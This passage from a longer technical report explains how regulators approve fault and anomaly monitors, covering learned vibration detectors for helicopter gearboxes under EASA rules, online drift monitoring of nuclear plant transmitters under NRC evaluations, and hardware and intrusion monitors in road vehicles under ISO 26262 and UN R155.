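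## Approving vibration monitors for helicopter gearboxes

Vibration monitoring of helicopter gearboxes is probably the best-documented case of a learned detector moving from research into approval rules. According to the *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2024/009/R* (2024) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a helicopter can have more than a hundred rotor and transmission parts whose failure could be catastrophic. Since the early 1990s, North Sea helicopters have carried health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS), which record vibration in flight. Maintenance staff download the data and check for alerts between flights.

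In 2002, a chip detector, a magnet that collects metal particles from the oil, gave a warning in a Super Puma's main gearbox. Mechanics removed the gearbox, and an inspection revealed a large crack in the bevel pinion, one of the gears that carry engine power to the rotor. HUMS had raised no alert. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012), the chip warning was luck, because this type of crack normally sheds no metal and a secondary crack happened to release a fragment.

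The CAA's own tests with seeded defects had also shown that HUMS thresholds could miss faults. The CAA hired GE Aviation to develop a machine-learned detector with the operator Bristow Helicopters, and the work ran from 2004 to 2009.

### Condition indicators

HUMS reduces each vibration recording to condition indicators, which are numbers designed to respond to particular mechanical changes. One measures vibration at the shaft's rotation frequency and rises if the shaft is unbalanced. Another measures vibration at the frequency at which gear teeth meet, and a third measures how impulsive the signal is.

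Several of the cracked pinion's indicators had drifted, but drift is common in healthy gearboxes too. Only one indicator was high compared with the rest of the fleet, and it had been high before the drift began. A threshold low enough to catch the crack would probably have raised alerts on many healthy gearboxes.

GE modelled normal behaviour instead of training a classifier, because component faults are rare and the same type of fault can look different each time. But Bristow's records were not a clean sample of healthy gearboxes. Sensors had failed unnoticed, and overhaul workshops rarely reported what they found in the gearboxes they dismantled.

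Most components had four models. Two used eight indicators of vibration energy, shaft vibration and gear vibration, and the other two used a pair of indicators that included impulsiveness. GE kept the two sets of indicators apart so that the other indicators were less likely to hide a change in one.

Each set had an absolute model, which compares a gearbox's indicators with the fleet's, and a trend model, which first subtracts the median of the component's own history. Suppose an indicator has been at 2.0 for 200 readings and jumps to 2.6, while some healthy gearboxes run at 3.0. The absolute model may not flag 2.6 as unusual, but the trend model's input rises from 0 to 0.6. If the new level lasts for more than 200 readings, the median moves to 2.6 and the input returns to 0, so the trend model is better at detecting sudden changes than long-standing ones.

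### Fitting a model to contaminated data

The models are Gaussian mixtures, the kind of density estimate that LatAD uses for plant data. The density of normal data at a reading x is

density(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + w₃N₃(x) + …

where each N is a bell-shaped cluster and each w is that cluster's share of the data. A mixture fitted to all the records would learn the faults as well. Suppose 60% of readings of one indicator cluster around 2, 35% around 4, and 5% around 7 because one helicopter has a loose sensor. If all three clusters have a standard deviation of 0.3, the density at 7 is a twelfth of the density at 2, so a reading of 7 looks only slightly unusual. Without the third cluster, 7 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre and its density is practically zero.

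Deleting a cluster is risky if it contains both good and bad data. GE therefore started with more clusters than the data seemed to need, which makes it easier to separate good data from bad. The software then scored how well each cluster represented gearboxes in general and removed the least representative ones. An engineer controlled how much it removed by estimating the share of bad data. The usual setting was 1 or 2, but GE used 8 for Bristow's data because sensor faults were common.

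This method assumes that bad data are unusual across the fleet. The CAA acknowledges that enough bad data would count as normal. The method could also remove the cluster for a healthy but rare way of running, which would cause false alarms.

### From fitness score to alert

The detector gives each new reading a fitness score. Readings that fit the remaining clusters less well get lower scores. In the first version, each model had its own threshold and raised an alert when three of the last four scores were below it.

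GE later converted the scores to a "probability of anomaly" between 0 and 1, so that all the models could share a threshold of 0.9. The software simulated readings from the model of normal behaviour and fitted an extreme value distribution, which describes how unusual the most extreme readings tend to be. The probability of anomaly shows where a new score falls in that distribution. A value of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a fault, because the calculation uses no information about how often faults occur.

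When GE ran the detector on the 2002 data, the trend model's score for the cracked pinion became clearly abnormal about 40 flying hours before the gearbox was removed. The absolute model also raised an alert before the removal, and once GE had rebuilt the models, that alert came about 40 hours ahead.

This is good evidence that combining indicators can reveal a crack that separate thresholds miss. But it is only one crack, and the developers knew about it from the start because it was a main reason for the programme. A held-out fault test on many kinds of damage would be stronger evidence about unseen faults.

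### The trials on Bristow's fleet

Bristow tried the detector on its European fleet of AS332L Super Pumas, which numbered 15 when the programme began. The first trial ran from May to November 2006, with alerts counted from June, and the second ran through 2008. A server in Southampton collected the fleet's data from Aberdeen every night.

| | 2006 trial | 2008 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
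| Alerts from existing HUMS | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Alerts from learned detector | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| Learned detector's alerts per 100 flying hours | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| Learned detector's alerts with threshold at 0.98 | not calculated | 587 |

In 2006, the learned detector raised roughly as many alerts as a system that engineers had been adjusting for about 15 years. Most came from a few helicopters with persistent problems, many of them faulty sensors. The last row is a recalculation after the 2008 trial, using a threshold GE had chosen for military Chinooks. That threshold would have cut alerts by 61%.

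GE also described 15 example cases for each trial. Three cases in the second set date from 2007. One case from each set appears in two rows of this table.

| Outcome | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Only the learned detector found the fault | 6 | 1 |
| Both systems found it | 4 | 9 |
| Only existing HUMS found it | 1 | 0 |
| False or premature alert from existing HUMS | 1 | 1 |
| False or premature alert from learned detector | 2 | 1 |
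| Cause unknown | 2 | 4 |

Five of the six faults that only the learned detector found in the first set were in the monitoring equipment, not the helicopter. The sixth was a possible gearbox fault. Bristow removed that gearbox because its oil contained metal, but nobody identified the source.

The fault the detector missed was damage to three tail rotor hinge bearings. The damage showed mainly in one indicator, and the eight-indicator models were probably not sensitive enough to a change in just one. Similar damage on other helicopters may also have contaminated the training data. GE added models that used only shaft vibration, and these flagged the damage when GE reran the data. This was a sensible fix, but the rerun did not test the new models on an unseen fault, because GE already knew about the hinge damage.

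With the threshold at 0.98, 14 of the second 15 cases would still have raised an alert. But GE selected these examples, and they are not a complete list of the fleet's faults, so 14 out of 15 does not measure coverage.

The biggest weakness of the trials is that Bristow could not obtain a workshop report on any gearbox it had removed for abnormal vibration or metal contamination. GE judged alerts by whether Bristow decided maintenance was necessary and whether the data returned to normal afterwards. An alert that led Bristow to replace a healthy gearbox could pass both tests, since the new gearbox has its own vibration pattern. The trials show that the detector was practical and found many faulty sensors, but they can't show what share of gearbox faults it catches.

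The CAA nevertheless concluded that such detectors would raise transmission monitoring to a satisfactory level and recommended them for helicopters supporting the UK's offshore industry.

### Three accidents

On April 1, 2009, a newer Super Puma, registered G-REDL, was flying from a North Sea platform to Aberdeen when its main gearbox broke up and the rotor separated. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), produced for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), found that one of the eight planet gears in the gearbox's second stage had fractured from metal fatigue. These gears turn on bearings while circling a central gear.

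Maintenance staff had found a metal particle on a chip detector 36 flying hours earlier but did not recognise it as a sign of damage to the gear. The detection methods in use gave no further indication. A ring of magnets inside the gearbox also made debris less likely to reach the detector. FlightGlobal reports that HUMS had also recorded chip indications, but that nobody on the ground noticed them.

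Vibration was a poor way to detect this fault. A bearing's vibration is weak and fades with distance, and the sensor's distance from a planet gear keeps changing as the gear circles. To find damaged planet gear bearings, the manufacturer relied mainly on the metal they shed. Jarvis and Sleight describe a review of every known case on this helicopter type in which the outer surface of a planet gear bearing had flaked. The vibration data showed no change in any of these cases, so a learned detector using the same indicators would have missed them too.

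An accident can still happen if staff find metal particles but misread them. In 1980, a similar gearbox failure in Brunei killed all 12 people on an older Puma. Debris had collected for six weeks, but staff had misunderstood an unfamiliar metric term in the manual and misjudged how much was allowed.

The second accident happened near Turøy, Norway, on April 29, 2016, when an EC225 registered LN-OJF lost its rotor, killing all 13 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma* attributes the accident to the failure of a second-stage planet gear, as in G-REDL. This time there was no warning. AIN's *Fatigue Fracture Blamed in Fatal EC225 Crash in Norway* (2018) quotes the investigators' finding that cracks began at a tiny surface pit and grew undetected beneath the surface.

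The Accident Investigation Board Norway (2018) found that the chip detection system gave no warning and had limited potential to do so. It asked EASA to set performance requirements for such systems. Flight Safety Australia's *Planet gears implicated in Norway helicopter crash* reports that the investigators had earlier judged existing warning systems unlikely to detect a planet gear fracture of this kind. The crack is a clear example of an unseen fault, because it grew in a way that the gearbox's designers had not anticipated.

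In the third accident, the monitor worked. On December 27, 2016, HUMS on a Sikorsky S-92A recorded several readings above an alert threshold for a bearing in the tail rotor controls. According to AAIB's *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018), an engineer who checked the data that night noticed an anomaly but not these readings, partly because of how the software displayed them, and the helicopter went back into service.

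HUMS recorded more exceedances on the next day's first flight, but nobody was due to see them until the helicopter returned to Aberdeen. On its next take-off, the helicopter turned 45° without any command from the pilots, who attributed this to the wind and flew on. They lost all control of the tail rotor while landing on a platform. The helicopter spun through about 180° and stopped near the edge of the deck, but nobody was hurt.

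| Accident | Detectable in the data? | Flagged? | Acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-REDL, 2009 | Yes in metal debris; doubtful in vibration | Yes, a particle 36 flying hours earlier | Staff did not recognise gear damage |
| LN-OJF, 2016 | Unlikely with existing systems | No | There was no warning to act on |
| G-WNSR, 2016 | Yes | Yes, the day before | No |

The existing thresholds had already caught the fault on G-WNSR, but the response to it failed, so a more sensitive anomaly model would have made little difference. The AAIB therefore recommended (UNKG-2018-007) that EASA require near real-time analysis of vibration data, with any exceedance available to the crew at least before take-off and after landing.

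### EASA's three purposes for a monitor

EASA rewrote its guidance in 2024, partly in response to that recommendation. The new text, called AMC1 29.1465, appears in EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024) and describes an acceptable way to show that a vibration monitor meets the certification rules for large helicopters. The evidence it asks for depends on what the monitor is for:

| Purpose | Role of the monitor | Evidence of detection |
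|---|---|---|
| Supplementary information | None in safety; it can't replace any inspection | None required under this rule |
| Meeting an operating rule, such as the one for offshore flights | Extra protection on top of measures that are already adequate | Indirect evidence is enough, followed by checks in service |
| Credit | Helps keep the helicopter airworthy, for example by replacing an inspection | Direct evidence |

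Direct evidence includes service experience on the same or similar helicopters, tests in which a defect is seeded or develops naturally, and trials in which engineers deliberately unbalance or misalign a part. Indirect evidence includes the technology's track record elsewhere and models of how a fault produces vibration. When a monitor is installed to comply with an operating rule, EASA can approve it before it has alert thresholds for every component, if the manufacturer plans to set them from service data.

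The amendment advises manufacturers that choose to offer cockpit alerts, but it does not make the AAIB's recommendation compulsory. EASA considers it very difficult to make vibration alerts reliable enough to justify telling a pilot to land immediately, which could itself be dangerous over the sea.

### What a monitor must show to earn credit

The manufacturer first has to name the failure that the monitor will prevent. It then has to show that a detectable stage of damage systematically comes before that failure. The manufacturer could not show this for a crack like LN-OJF's if the crack grew to fracture without a repeatable change in vibration.

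The warning must also come early enough. EASA defines the prognostic interval as the shortest safe operating time after damage becomes detectable. Its general standard is that this interval must be at least three times the longest permitted gap between data reviews, to give staff three chances to see the warning. The cracked pinion's 40 hours would allow reviews up to about 13 flying hours apart. G-WNSR's bearing failed the day after the exceedances the engineer missed, so a monitor relying on that warning would probably need a review between flights.

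At each review, a clearly detectable fault must have a "very high" chance of triggering an alert. EASA gives no percentage, but it outlines a calculation for a single indicator. For example, if a cracked gear gives readings that average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.8, a threshold of 6 is five standard deviations below the average, and the monitor would miss about one reading in 3.5 million.

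The engineer must also allow for the worst combination of helicopter, assembly and flight conditions, and for the small number of tests. If the worst case lowers the average to 9 and the engineer doubles the standard deviation to 1.6, the monitor misses 3% of readings. Most of the apparent certainty came from assuming that a few tests had captured all the variation.

### How many tests EASA expects

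The number of direct evidence points EASA suggests depends on how serious the failure is and on the monitor's class, with Class 1 needing the most. Each point is usually one test.

| Class of monitor | Tests if the failure is major | Tests if it is hazardous | Tests if it is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

A complex monitor that meets the standard targets is in Class 1. It moves up one class if the manufacturer shows that it is not complex, and another if it meets higher targets. Independent inspections that could catch the damage without the monitor can also move it up a class. The manufacturer assesses the failure's progression and its detection separately, so the two can be in different classes.

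Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a monitor to extend the interval between pinion inspections from 10 flying hours to 100. A failure would be catastrophic, and tests show a prognostic interval of 45 hours. Staff must therefore review the data at least every 15 hours, which matches EASA's recommended practice.

In comparable tests, the slowest crack takes four times as long to cause failure as the fastest. EASA allows a factor of up to ten for a progression that is not complex, so this part is in Class 2 and needs five tests. Vibration varies greatly between helicopters, so detection is complex and needs seven tests. The total is 12 tests.

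If staff reviewed the data every seven hours, the 45-hour interval would cover more than six reviews. That would meet the higher target for progression, so progression would need only four tests. Detection would still need seven unless the manufacturer either showed that a missed fault was extremely unlikely or kept a suitable independent inspection.

A test that measures how fast damage grows may not always show whether the monitor would detect that damage in service. To measure growth, engineers may seed a large defect and run the gearbox under heavy load, but this can change the vibration that the monitor would measure in service. Established methods for studying fatigue cracks may replace some of the tests of damage growth.

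If the seven tests were a random sample, seven detections would show with 95% confidence only that coverage is at least 65%. EASA expects engineers to learn how the damage affects vibration, test under conservative conditions and add safety factors, instead of estimating coverage from a random sample. This is reasonable for a well-understood crack in a particular gear, but it does not give a coverage figure for the whole gearbox.

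EASA accepts a service event in place of a test only if it provides comparable information, such as a clear link between the damage and the indicator. Without workshop reports that link is missing, so the Bristow trials would contribute very little, though the 2002 pinion might count as one data point.

### Failures of the monitor itself

A monitor can also miss a fault because a sensor has failed or its data are corrupt. If the monitor is the only safeguard against a defect that could cause a catastrophic failure, EASA limits such malfunctions to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

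The monitor's limit is less strict if the manufacturer keeps independent inspections or shows that damage leading to a failure rarely begins. For the second option, damage may begin at most 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour if the resulting failure is catastrophic, 10⁻⁴ if hazardous and 10⁻³ if major. If the manufacturer uses data from similar gearboxes to show a rate of at most 10⁻⁵, the monitor's limit relaxes to 10⁻⁷. In one of EASA's examples, the manufacturer can show only a rate of 10⁻⁴, and EASA suggests a limit of 10⁻⁸ for the monitor.

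Showing a rate of 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence from service records alone would take about 300,000 flying hours without a case. The two Bristow trials together totalled about 21,000 hours. These limits also don't apply to a monitor that is working properly but fails to recognise a crack. EASA deals with that risk through the detection tests, which have no numerical target.

### Controlled service introduction

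Because tests leave many assumptions unconfirmed, EASA expects a controlled service introduction, a planned period of collecting evidence after approval. It recommends that this period cover at least eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flying hours. Operators can normally use the monitor's credit from the start, although EASA may grant only part of it if important evidence is still to come.

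One target for this period is for the monitoring to identify 100% of the damage that occurs in the monitored parts. If damage begins once in 100,000 flying hours, the expected number of cases in 5,000 hours is 0.05, so usually no damage will occur. EASA therefore applies this target only if damage occurs.

The period provides much better evidence about false alarms. EASA suggests a limit of fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 flying hours across the fleet, or fewer than five in the minimum period. EASA counts only alerts that lead to unnecessary maintenance, not those that staff dismiss after looking at the data. At the alert rate in the 2008 trial, a fleet would produce about 680 alerts in 5,000 hours, or about 265 with the threshold at 0.98. Staff would have to dismiss nearly all the false alerts without dismissing any alert caused by a real fault.

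### Where learned detectors stand

The EASA guidance explicitly allows alerts that use machine learning, including models of normal behaviour built from fleet data, but these alerts must pass the same demonstration as ordinary thresholds. If the manufacturer leaves them out of that demonstration, they are only a supplementary feature, and nobody may rely on them for credit, even to help decide whether an ordinary alert is real. The manufacturer must also tell staff what to do when the learned detector and the ordinary thresholds disagree.

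These provisions apply only to vibration monitors, not to AI in aircraft generally. EASA no longer recognises the FAA's older HUMS guidance for approving these monitors, so a manufacturer that followed it would still have to meet EASA's own requirements.

A learned detector may need more evidence than a simple threshold. EASA's suggested test numbers assume that the processing method isn't new, and the use of standard techniques proven in the industry is one sign that a monitor isn't complex. A score that combines eight indicators also needs a more elaborate analysis than the single-indicator calculation.

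A learned detector can receive credit for detecting a known kind of crack in a particular gear if tests show that it gives enough warning. Unforeseen faults that it might also catch don't qualify, because the manufacturer has to name each failure and show how it develops. An operator can still benefit from alerts about such faults, but has to keep the inspections it would need without those alerts.

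## Approving sensor-drift monitors in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have also let plants rely on monitors instead of routine checks for sensor drift, a much simpler fault than a cracked gear. A reactor's pressure, level and flow transmitters turn a physical quantity into an electrical signal, which drifts from the true value over time. The reactor shuts down automatically when the pressure reading passes a limit called the trip setpoint, so a transmitter that reads low could delay the shutdown. Engineers allow for some drift when they choose the setpoint. To keep drift within that allowance, US plants have traditionally calibrated every safety-related transmitter at each refuelling outage, typically every 18 to 24 months.

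Technicians find nothing to correct in most of these calibrations. The *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, a 2006 survey that the University of Tennessee wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that fewer than 5% of the calibrated channels needed maintenance. Each calibration cost $900 to $2,000. A plant that calibrated 100 channels at $1,500 each would spend $150,000 per outage, at least $142,500 of it on instruments that needed no maintenance. Calibration also exposes technicians to radiation, and they may accidentally put a good instrument out of adjustment.

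Plants usually have several redundant transmitters for each important quantity. With online monitoring, software compares their readings while the reactor runs, and technicians calibrate the ones that disagree with the rest. The monitor can't shut the reactor down, but safety still depends on it because the plant uses its results to decide which calibrations to skip, much as a helicopter operator with maintenance credit skips inspections.

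### From averages to learned models

All the methods estimate the true value and then measure how far each transmitter's reading is from the estimate. The simplest estimate is an average. Suppose four transmitters read 155.0, 155.2, 154.8 and 157.0 bar. Their average is 155.5 bar, so the last one deviates by 1.5 bar. If the true pressure is 155.0 bar, its error is 2.0 bar. The deviation is smaller than the error because the drifting transmitter's own reading raises the average, an effect engineers call spillover.

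The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US utilities' research body, developed a weighted average that reduces spillover. In its Instrumentation and Calibration Monitoring Program (ICMP), each transmitter earns a point for every other transmitter that it agrees with. If agreement means a difference of at most 0.5 bar, the first three transmitters earn two points each and the fourth earns none:

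estimate = (2 × 155.0 + 2 × 155.2 + 2 × 154.8) / 6 = 155.0

The fourth transmitter now deviates by the full 2.0 bar. Apart from the tolerance, this calculation uses only the current readings.

The Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET), from Argonne National Laboratory, learns from plant history by storing a selection of past healthy states. Each state is a list of readings from a group of related sensors, usually fewer than 30. When new readings arrive, the software calculates how similar they are to each stored state and combines the stored states using weights based on those similarities. The weights also account for similarity between the stored states, so that near-duplicates don't count twice.

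Suppose there are two stored states whose similarity to each other is 0.5, and the new readings have a similarity of 0.9 to state 1 and 0.6 to state 2. The weights must satisfy

w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0.9

0.5w₁ + w₂ = 0.6

which gives w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.2. If a flow sensor read 100 in state 1 and 90 in state 2, its estimate is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98. A reading of 101 leaves a residual of 3, and a statistical test decides whether such residuals have lasted long enough to matter.

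Other learned methods include autoencoders, described earlier, and models that predict each sensor's reading from the others. Learned models use different kinds of sensor, so they may detect a drift that affects every redundant transmitter at once, which averaging can't. But they need training data that are free of errors and cover all future operating conditions, and the uncertainty of their estimates is harder to calculate.

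### Which methods the NRC reviewed

In *On-Line Monitoring of Instrument Channel Performance* (Davis, 1998), EPRI asked the NRC for general approval to use online monitoring to extend calibration intervals. The proposal described both ICMP and MSET. *Summary of Meeting to Discuss the Staff's Review of EPRI Topical Report* (Olshan, 2000) records that EPRI presented MSET, which three reactors were already using, to NRC staff.

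In an evaluation issued on July 24, 2000, the NRC staff approved the concept of online monitoring but reviewed neither algorithm, leaving the choice to each plant. EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) reprints the evaluation. In 2021 the NRC reviewed a particular method, from Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), but that method uses averaging.

| Method | Learned from plant history? | NRC evaluation of 2000 | NRC evaluation of 2021 |
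|---|---|---|---|
| AMS averaging | No | Not in the proposal | Approved, with conditions |
| ICMP weighted averaging | No | In the proposal, not reviewed | Not covered |
| MSET | Yes | In the proposal, not reviewed | Not covered |
| Neural networks | Yes | Not in the proposal | Not covered |

Neither decision approved a machine-learned monitor.

### The fourteen requirements of 2000

EPRI proposed that plants calibrate at least one transmitter from each redundant set at every refuelling, plus any that the monitor flagged. With four transmitters in a set and a two-year fuel cycle, plants would calibrate each one at least every eight years, which was also the maximum interval.

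NRC staff identified four inherent weaknesses. Online monitoring checks a transmitter only at the plant's normal operating point, and it compares the reading with an estimate that is less accurate than a calibration standard. The result is not traceable to national standards, and technicians see the instruments less often. The staff still concluded that frequent checks gave more assurance overall than one calibration per outage, provided that each plant met all the applicable requirements out of a list of fourteen. These were among the most important:

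| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Calculate the estimate's uncertainty and allow for it | The estimate takes the place of an accurate reference |
| Leave out transmitters that normally read near the top or bottom of their range | Some failures would look like normal readings |
| Distinguish instrument drift from a real change in the process | Both can happen at once |
| Add an allowance for checking at only one operating point | A transmitter can be right at normal pressure and wrong at the trip setpoint |
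| Show with high confidence (95%/95%) that accepted drift is within the setpoint's allowance | The shutdown must still come in time |
| Apply nuclear quality-assurance rules to the algorithm and software | The results decide which safety instruments go uncalibrated |
| Test every function with known signals before each scheduled check | The staff had not reviewed any algorithm |

The second requirement matters, for example, when monitoring emergency feedwater flow. This flow is normally zero, so a transmitter that has failed at zero gives the same reading as the working transmitters beside it until an emergency, when the operators need its reading.

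The allowance for a single operating point came from an EPRI study of about 6,700 calibrations at 18 plants. The study found that transmitters were as likely to drift upward as downward, and that redundant transmitters did not tend to drift together. The staff accepted EPRI's figures only for transmitter types in the study or for others that plants could show were at least as good.

The uncertainty requirement is probably the hardest for a learned model. NRC's 2006 survey gives a formula for the deviation at which a plant must declare a transmitter inoperable. If the errors are independent,

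limit = √(drift² + test equipment² + calibration² − estimate² − single point²)

The first three terms are allowances already in the setpoint calculation, and the last two are uncertainties that monitoring adds. Suppose the drift allowance is 1.2% of the transmitter's range over an 18-month cycle. A plant that checks every three months can use only 15/18 of it, or 1.0%, because the transmitter may drift further before the next check. With 0.5% each for test equipment and calibration, 0.25% for the single operating point and 0.5% for the estimate, the limit is 1.09%. If the estimate's uncertainty is 1.0%, the limit falls to 0.66%, and at 1.2% no allowance remains.

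US utilities did not use the approval to reduce calibrations. Shumaker says in *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies*, a funding proposal from AMS, that the industry found a few of the fourteen requirements too restrictive and expensive. The French utility EDF, by contrast, had its regulator's approval by 2006 and was using a form of averaging across its reactors.

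### The 2021 approval

AMS submitted its own method in 2020, in a report that AMS (2021) describes as addressing the fourteen requirements. Holonich (2021), in *-A Verification of AMS Topical Report AMS-TR-0720R2*, dates the NRC's final evaluation of the method to August 11, 2021. The NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* explains the reasoning. The software averages the readings from a redundant set of transmitters and flags any transmitter whose deviation from the average exceeds a limit.

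The method covers only pressure, level and flow transmitters. It collects data during start-up and shutdown as well as normal running, so it checks more of each transmitter's range than it could at a single operating point. If the plant can't justify leaving the part of the range it never uses unchecked, the transmitter stays on scheduled calibration. The limit for flagging a transmitter should be lower than the drift the plant's setpoint calculations allow, but not so low that it flags many healthy transmitters. A plant may propose a different way of setting the limit if it is compatible with those calculations.

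The evaluation cites analyses of 35 ways three types of transmitter can fail. Drift monitoring can identify 31 of these (89%), but the share of actual failures it detects may differ because some modes are far more common than others. The other four involve changes in the transmitter's internal fluid or blocked holes that slow its response. Routine calibration doesn't test for these either, and AMS adds an analysis of signal noise that can reveal a slow transmitter.

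The best evidence on performance comes from Sizewell B in Britain, where manual calibration and online monitoring ran side by side. Nuclear Engineering International's *The Sizewell B experience* dates the plant's licence approval to 2003–4, and Shumaker and Hashemian (2019) report more than a decade of use. The two methods agreed on 81.8% of calibrations. In 17.7%, the monitor flagged a transmitter that passed the manual check, and in 0.5% the monitor missed a problem that the manual check found.

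The monitor's misses were 0.5% of all calibrations, which is a larger share of the faulty transmitters. If 10% of the transmitters needed adjustment, as AMS reports from US data, the monitor caught 95% of those. If only 5% needed it, the monitor caught 90%. The false alarms are acceptable because each leads only to a calibration that the plant would have done without the monitor. In the 10% case, the monitor would flag about 27% of transmitters, and the plant could skip calibrating the other 73%.

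### Drift common to all the transmitters

Averaging can't detect an equal drift in every transmitter, because each one's deviation from the average stays the same, as shown earlier. In 1987, oil leaked slowly from a set of redundant pressure transmitters at the Millstone 3 plant in Connecticut, and they all drifted in the same direction. The plant stayed within its design limits, and the NRC's survey describes this as the only noted case of such drift.

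NRC staff asked AMS for evidence that common drift would not go unnoticed. AMS compared monitoring results with hundreds of later calibrations and found no case of it, and none had appeared at Sizewell B either. This evidence is reassuring but limited. If the data covered 300 transmitters in sets of four, there would be only 75 sets. Finding no case in 75 sets is compatible, at 95% confidence, with common drift in up to 4% of sets per calibration interval. EPRI's much larger drift study suggests that the true rate is lower.

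As a safeguard, a technician still calibrates one transmitter from each set by hand, applying known pressures across its whole range. This can reveal drift shared by the whole set, as well as errors at the trip setpoint, where the monitor has no data during normal running. It also keeps the calibration traceable to national standards and lets the technician inspect the instrument. It does not test the other transmitters, so an error in one of them that appears only far from the operating point can go undetected until that transmitter is calibrated.

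If most of the transmitters in a set drift together, the monitor may flag a healthy one, as in the earlier example with three temperature sensors. A technician who finds that a flagged transmitter is accurate should therefore suspect the others.

EPRI's proposal required plants to calibrate at least one sensor in each set at every refuelling. The AMS method instead gives each set a "backstop", the longest time it may run without such a calibration. Sets whose sensors are more likely to drift together get shorter backstops, and the plant can adjust a backstop as data accumulate. This saves more work, but if a set's backstop is two fuel cycles, a common drift could last twice as long as it could with calibration at every refuelling.

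### Conditions and approved plants

The 2021 evaluation replaces the fourteen requirements with five action items for plants. A plant must propose changes to its operating licence and explain how it will use backstops and set the limit for flagging. When monitoring reveals an error, the plant must attribute it to the transmitter until tests show that other equipment in the signal path is responsible.

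Many plants had stopped testing how quickly their transmitters respond, and often cited regular calibration as part of the reason. A plant that calibrates less often must check whether that reason still holds.

Vogtle in Georgia was the first US plant to adopt the method. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2022) lists a meeting on September 13, 2022 about the proposed change at units 1 and 2. According to AMS, the NRC later approved the change. An undated AMS count lists six reactor units with approval and 11 more with requests submitted. The utility group NextEra has asked to use the method at five units across its St. Lucie, Point Beach and Seabrook plants.

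### Learned models after 2021

The NRC evaluations do not rule out learned models. The 2000 requirements apply to any algorithm, and the 2006 survey explains MSET and neural networks in detail so that staff can assess a plant's request. But the survey states that the NRC endorses none of the methods, and that a plant would need to fully describe and justify its choice. The 2021 approval doesn't help such a plant show how uncertain a learned model's estimates are, which is the hardest part.

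Plants can still use learned models for advice. At Palo Verde in Arizona, software derived from MSET detected a failed temperature sensor and a failed seal on a reactor coolant pump. Comparing redundant transmitters is not meant to detect a failed pump seal, and the plant could benefit from the warning without skipping any calibrations.

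## Monitors in road vehicles

A car may carry monitors for hardware faults, for intruders on its internal network, and for conditions that a learned driving system can't handle. Different rules apply to each, and only the standard for hardware faults sets a coverage figure.

### Hardware faults

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, is adapted from IEC 61508. It ranks hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D for the most serious, such as losing the steering at speed. Two of its hardware metrics build on diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect.

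The single-point fault metric concerns failures that can cause harm on their own, either because nothing checks for them or because they get past the check:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of such failures) / (rate of all safety-related hardware failures)

The latent fault metric concerns hidden failures that cause harm only in combination with another failure, such as a dead monitoring circuit:

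latent fault metric = 1 − (rate of hidden failures) / (rate of all safety-related hardware failures, minus the single-point ones)

The targets are 99% and 90% at ASIL D, and 90% and 60% at ASIL B.

Suppose an accelerator pedal circuit has 200 safety-related failures per billion hours. Half are in the pedal sensor and could make the car accelerate by itself. The other half are in the computer that checks the sensor, and these matter only if the sensor fails too. If the check catches 98% of the sensor failures, it misses two per billion hours, and the single-point metric is 1 − 2/200 = 99%. If a test at start-up finds 85 of the 100 failures in the checking computer, 15 stay hidden, and the latent metric is 1 − 15/198 = 92.4%. If the test found only 80, the latent metric would be 89.9%, just short of the target.

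A learned detector could replace that check if engineers showed that it catches 98% of the sensor's failures before the car becomes dangerous, which may be only a fraction of a second after the failure. By the formula for fault injection, catching all of 149 randomly chosen failures would support that figure with 95% confidence. Such a test is practical because a pedal sensor can fail in only a few ways, such as sticking, drifting or losing its signal. The standard's tables of typical coverage describe conventional checks, so the engineers would have to supply this evidence themselves. They would also have to count failures of the computer that runs the detector.

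Unseen faults get no credit in this calculation, for the same reason as in IEC 61508. The metrics also cover only random hardware failures, not mistakes that a model learned from its training data. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues point out in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) that ISO 26262 does not address the peculiarities of machine learning.

### Intrusions on the internal network

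The computers in a car exchange messages over the Controller Area Network (CAN). Each message carries an identifier for its content, such as engine speed. CAN has no built-in authentication, so anyone who gains access to the network can send false messages under any identifier.

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of selling new vehicles. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the security vendor VicOne, the EU has applied it to every new vehicle since July 2024, and Great Britain began applying it to new vehicle types in June 2026. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and then an approval for each vehicle type. Paragraph 7.3.7, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Cybersecurity*, requires measures that detect and prevent attacks on vehicles of that type, help the manufacturer monitor threats, and provide data for investigating attacks.

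The regulation sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms. The approval authority checks the manufacturer's documents and tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle. A manufacturer can therefore get approval with a detector that misses many kinds of attack, if the authority accepts the risk assessment used to justify it.

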